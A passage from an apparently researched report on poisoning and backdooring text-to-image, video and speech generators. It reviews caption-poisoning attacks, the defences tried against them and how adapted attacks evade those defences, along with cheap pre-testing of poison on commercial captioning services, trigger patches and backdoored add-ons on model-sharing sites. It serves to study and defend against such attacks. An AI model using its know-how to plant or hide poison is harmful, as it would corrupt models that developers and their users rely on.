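These numbers make the attack look somewhat easier than it is. The poison for all 25 concepts made up a quarter of the training set. Wu and colleagues also used only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model, so at the LAION-Aesthetic rate an attacker would need to plant about 175 pictures to get 125 that fool it. They counted any generated picture that didn't show the requested concept as a success, even if it didn't show what the attacker wanted.

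A Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, 2.5% of them poisoned, failed 97% of the time. However, a model trained on so few pictures may draw many things badly even without poison, and the 9% failure rate used as the clean baseline comes from a different model.

### Defending the captions

A developer can try to disrupt the hidden changes by giving the captioning model a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each picture, while still training the generator on the original. Wu and colleagues tested this defense against the basic attack and a version adapted to survive compression.

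| Change before captioning | Wrong captions, basic attack | Generator failures, basic attack | Wrong captions, adapted attack | Generator failures, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

A filter that checks whether the caption matches the picture had a similar weakness. While discarding 5% of clean pictures, it removed all of the basic poison but only 6% of the adapted poison. The adapted attack assumes that the attacker knows exactly which defences the developer uses.

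Using several captioning models helped only partly. When the developer chose among three captions largely at random, 38% of the poisoned pictures still got a wrong caption, and the generator failed 60% of the time. Always choosing the caption with the best score for fit made things worse, because the adapted attack also fools the program that scores the captions.

The strongest defence used a diffusion model to clean every picture before captioning, which cut wrong captions to 1.7%. But the cleaning also blurred away detail, and the captions were so poor that a developer would have had to discard over a quarter of the data. Cleaning took about 45 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so a thousand cards would need about ten months to clean 600 million pictures, though newer hardware would be faster.

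### Captioning models the attacker can't inspect

The basic attack almost never worked on captioning models other than the one it was made for, so Wu and colleagues made a version that works against eight public image encoders at once. It produced wrong captions 42% of the time on Microsoft's commercial captioning service and 45% of the time on Google's.

An attacker can improve on those rates by paying to caption each picture in advance and keeping the ones that work. The services charged $0.60 and $1.50 per 1,000 captions, so finding 125 usable pictures would cost a few dollars at most. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures selected this way, the model failed 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The "over 73%" in the paper's summary refers to these failures, not to how often a commercial service is fooled.

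The researchers told both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. This may be reasonable for the captioning service alone, since a wrong caption does little harm to the person who requested it. The harm would come later, if a developer trained a generator on the captions.

An attacker can't test pictures in advance on a captioning model that a company uses only internally. The generators in the tests were trained on short captions of about 120 characters. One of the public captioning models was still easy to fool when asked for more detail, but the effect of long, consistently wrong captions on a generator is untested.

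*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes a single pattern that works on any picture and covers seven of the 577 small squares into which the captioning model divides an image. On 50 test pictures, the pattern made the model write the attacker's chosen word 94% to 96% of the time, averaged over several groups of words. The evidence is narrow because Parekh had full access to the model, tested only BLIP, which dates from 2022, and didn't train a generator on the captions. If someone poisoned a dataset with the pattern, a developer might find it easily, since the same squares would recur in every poisoned picture.

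CaptionFool succeeded 94% of the time in making BLIP write rare words such as "embonpoint", which never appeared in the captions of one of BLIP's main training sets. Replacing captions normally removes an attacker's odd trigger word, because the captioning model is unlikely to write it. CaptionFool suggests that a picture could make the model put such a word back, although nobody seems to have tested whether a generator trained on the new captions would learn a backdoor.

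Attackers could also poison preference data. *The Alignment Illusion* assumes that they can do this through a crowdsourcing platform, but says it did not verify this. Its results therefore don't show how easily someone could get poisoned comparisons into the data.

### Shared models and add-ons

Someone who publishes a model doesn't have to get past a developer's filters. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host generators that users have fine-tuned, along with small add-ons for a particular style or character. Any attack that requires fine-tuning or access to a model's weights could reach people through such a site.

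The sites face two separate dangers, malware and backdoors. Some kinds of model file can contain ordinary malware, a program that runs when a person opens the file and might steal passwords. Scanners can look for such programs, and file formats that store only numbers largely prevent them. A backdoored generator contains no such program. Its weights are the same kind of numbers as a clean model's, so a malware scan would not detect the backdoor and a safe file format would not prevent it. A news story about a "malicious model" may therefore be about malware rather than a backdoor.

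Add-ons would be a convenient way to spread a backdoor. At two bytes each, the 18 million parameters that BadBlocks changes would fit in a file of about 36 megabytes, while all of Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about two gigabytes. People also expect an add-on to change what a model draws, so an odd picture may not make them suspicious.

A backdoor has to stay hidden long enough for people to use and recommend the model. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) studied poisoned generators that produce unsafe images for harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The attack worked, but it also affected prompts the attacker hadn't targeted, which made it easier to notice. The paper attributes this partly to similarity between concepts, which also caused Nightshade's effects to spread from "dog" to "wolf". A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to be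 noticed this way.

Users could find a tampered model through public rankings, since the backdoor in the speech generator that Suri and colleagues built would have lowered its rank by only a few places. A company might also download a backdoored model and build a product on it, exposing customers who had never heard of the site the model came from.

*AI Data Security* advises companies to be cautious with any model whose developer can't certify that it was trained without known compromised data. Such a certificate would help only with poison that someone has already found. Model-sharing sites can't easily test every upload, because most detectors for text-to-image models need a prompt that contains the trigger.

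### Looking for real cases

In most published attacks on generators, researchers attacked their own copies of a model, and this work doesn't establish that anyone has released a poisoned image, video or audio generator to the public. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They looked for signs of one by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures.

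In Conceptual Captions 3M, the researchers found one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its new owner was a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough. About 180 million of its images had changed since the original release, mostly for innocent reasons as far as they could tell, and they could examine only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. They also ignored images that had changed very little, so they could have missed a subtle attack. The latest downloads they checked were from August 2022, before most of the attacks on generators existed.

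Images treated with Nightshade are the clearest example of poison that people have deliberately made available for scraping, since many artists have downloaded the tool. But the number of downloads doesn't measure how many treated images are online, how many a developer has collected, or how many would still work as poison after cleaning with a tool such as LightShed.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists, because the wrong picture produced by an activated backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake, and a company that found poisoned data could remove it without telling anyone. It is stronger evidence against attacks that need no trigger, because users would have quickly noticed if a popular generator had started drawing cats for "dog".

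LAION-5B shows how long unwanted material can stay in a widely used dataset. Its makers filtered it for illegal content before releasing it in 2022, but in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and eventually removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. As far as anyone knows, this was not poisoning. Poisoned images would probably be harder to find, because investigators could search for the illegal images using hashes of millions of known ones, and no comparable list exists for poisoned images.

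### Tested models and deployed ones

Researchers have mostly attacked models whose weights anyone can download, and many of these are now several years old.

| Kind of generator | Models that researchers have poisoned or backdoored |
|---|---|
| Images, from text | Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5, SDXL, DeepFloyd, FLUX |
| Images and text together | Janus-Pro, Liquid, Emu3, BAGEL, OmniGen2 |
| Video | LaVie, Open-Sora 1.2, CogVideoX-5b, small Wan2.1, Astra |
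| Driving video | VaViM |
| Speech | StyleTTS 2 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, appears to be the newest model in the first row. Even experiments on recent models often used a small version.

Much less is known about closed commercial systems, because outsiders can't add data to their training or inspect their weights. Clean preference training can weaken earlier poisoning, but according to *The Alignment Illusion*, it is unclear whether four generators from 2025 (OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and Imagen 4, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2) use preference training. Wu and colleagues found no concrete information about the training data or captions of the original FLUX.

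Nine of the ten documented models in Wu and colleagues' survey were trained at least partly on internet images, so outsiders can supply some of the training data. Tests on Microsoft's and Google's captioning services show that a commercial product can make the kind of mistake that AMP relies on. But both services are sold to the public, and neither company has said that it uses its service to caption the training data for its own image generators.
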